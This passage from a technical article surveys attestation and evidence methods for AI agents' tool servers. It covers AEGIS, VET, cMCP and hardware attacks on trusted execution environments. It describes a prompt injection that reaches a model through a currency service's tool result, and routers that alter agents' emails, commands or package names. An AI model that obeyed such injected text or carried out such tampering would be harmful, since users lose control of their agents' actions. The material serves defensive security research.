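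The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware returns the expected value, m*. The server fetches the rate, converts the sum and includes the injected paragraph in its tool result. The host adds this result to the model's context, so the injection reaches the model through a server that passed every check. The lease's list of permitted services doesn't block the injection, because the rate service is on the list.

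A careful reviewer might have required the server to accept only a number from the rate service, which would block the paragraph but not a false rate. The review would provide that protection, and attestation would show that the reviewed code is running.

The same distinction applies to deliberate attacks. If the reviewer missed a hidden function in a Trojan like those in MalTool, attestation would confirm that the Trojan was running unaltered. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity".

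### Small programs and reproducible builds

Xie and colleagues study API routers, which pass an agent's requests to one of several model providers. A router can read all the traffic. If the model proposes sending an email to the user's manager, a malicious router can change the address before the host receives the proposal. It can also alter shell commands, replace the names of software packages or steal passwords.

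Their design, AEGIS, puts only the code that handles message contents in a protected environment. Accounts and billing stay outside. The attacker is the router's operator, while the model and its provider are assumed honest. Before sending any content, software on the user's side checks the evidence ρ:

m_ρ = m* ∧ n_ρ = n ∧ h_ρ = H(cert)

After the measurement and the nonce, the third condition is that the evidence contains a hash of the current connection's certificate. Without this third condition, the operator could forward evidence from a machine running the expected code while handling the connection on another. After these checks, the user's software accepts only that certificate, so a program with a different one can't take over the connection. A tool server could use the same method, which would remove the need to trust a gate on the provider's side.

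Someone still has to determine m*. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and build instructions always produce the same bytes, a user can read the source, build it and compare its measurement with the one the operator published. AEGIS also requires the operator to record each release in a tamper-evident public log, so the operator can't secretly give one user a special version.

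This works best when there is little code to review. AEGIS's relay has 851 lines, or 1,236 by a broader count that puts the closest open-source alternative at 10,434. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code to test whether coding agents could review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The test is too small to show that such reviews are reliable, but it suggests they are feasible for a program of this size.

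The rest of the trusted base is much larger and includes the build tools, the base system image, the hardware and the software that checks the evidence. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that verifiers process data an attacker may have written, often with large libraries that have had serious bugs. A faulty verifier could accept false evidence from sound hardware.

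Most end users can't audit and rebuild a program, as *They don't care about this* (2026) notes. For closed-source tools, even experts outside the company can't, so users have to trust the expected measurement. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes running automated audits of the source code in a protected environment and linking their signed results to the measurement of the finished program. Users could then learn, without seeing the code, that the program had passed certain tests, but they would still depend on those tests to find any problem.

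### Evidence from ordinary remote services

The rate service in the example probably runs on ordinary servers and offers no attestation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to prove what such a service returned, or that a computation ran correctly. The paper assumes the attacker is the agent's host, which may replace the model, alter inputs or invent results. In VET, an identity document lists the agent's components and how to verify each one. The running times below are the researchers' rough estimates relative to an unprotected call.

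| Method | Suitable for | Relies on | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tool in protected hardware | Tools and models the operator runs locally | The hardware vendor and the protected environment | 1–1.3 times |
| Send calls through a relay in protected hardware | Remote services with public data | The same, plus the remote service | About the same |
| Notarised transcript | Remote services with private data | A notary and the remote service | 2–5 times |
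| Several parties repeat the work | Small programs that always give the same output | An honest majority | One full run for each party |
| Cryptographic proof | Very small computations | The mathematics | 100–10,000 times |

A notarised transcript lets a client prove what a server sent over TLS. An ordinary TLS transcript doesn't prove this, because the client has the session's keys and could have written it itself. To produce a notarised one, the client runs the connection jointly with a notary, who cannot read the contents. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the client can later reveal selected parts. The remote service doesn't have to change anything.

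In tests with five hosted models, the first notarised message took roughly 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, calls took about two to eight times as long, because each one resent the conversation so far. A relay in protected hardware added at most about 20%, but it handles the contents unencrypted.

Cryptographic proofs require no trust in hardware or a notary, but they are far too slow for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards.

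Anyone who stole the notary's signing key could also forge notarised transcripts. VET doesn't protect against replay of an old proof, and a dishonest host could withhold results it dislikes. Grigor and colleagues assume that the remote service behaves correctly. For the currency server, a transcript would show whether the server had altered the rate. If the attacker controlled the rate service, the transcript would accurately record the malicious paragraph the service sent.

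### Weaknesses in the hardware

Manufacturers generally exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine from their threat models. Researchers demonstrated one such attack on server memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated systems. With such a key, an attacker can sign false evidence about any program. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because the attack requires physical access.

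*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD servers without physical access.

Physical attacks are a particular concern for tool servers because the tool's operator may be the attacker and may own the machine. Renting a server from a large cloud company keeps the operator away from the hardware, but the user must then trust the cloud company. The verifier must also confirm that the evidence comes from that company's machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an additional endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine, so that an attacker can't pass off a computer at home as one in a guarded data centre.

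### Use with agents' tools

Many companies already offer language models that run in protected hardware, according to *πCreds* (2026). Attestation for agents' tools is mostly limited to prototypes and previews. Archestra's *attestable-mcp-server* entry describes a server that sends its evidence during connection setup, so a host can check it first. The project's to-do list still included a client to demonstrate this.

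The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says that running MCP servers in attested environments mitigates tool poisoning. It does so only when someone changes a tool's description after it has been reviewed.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a related project, cMCP, an open-source gateway that runs inside protected hardware and checks each tool call against a written policy. It attests the gateway rather than the tool. The evidence includes a hash of the policy, so an outside auditor can tell whether an administrator replaced the policy after approval, but not whether the policy was good.

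In July 2026, cMCP was a Developer Preview. Its verifier had verified genuine evidence from AMD and Intel machines, but Siddique described attestation of the tool server as "Phase 2 work". An auditor could therefore confirm which policy had allowed a call to `convert_currency`, but not which program had answered it.
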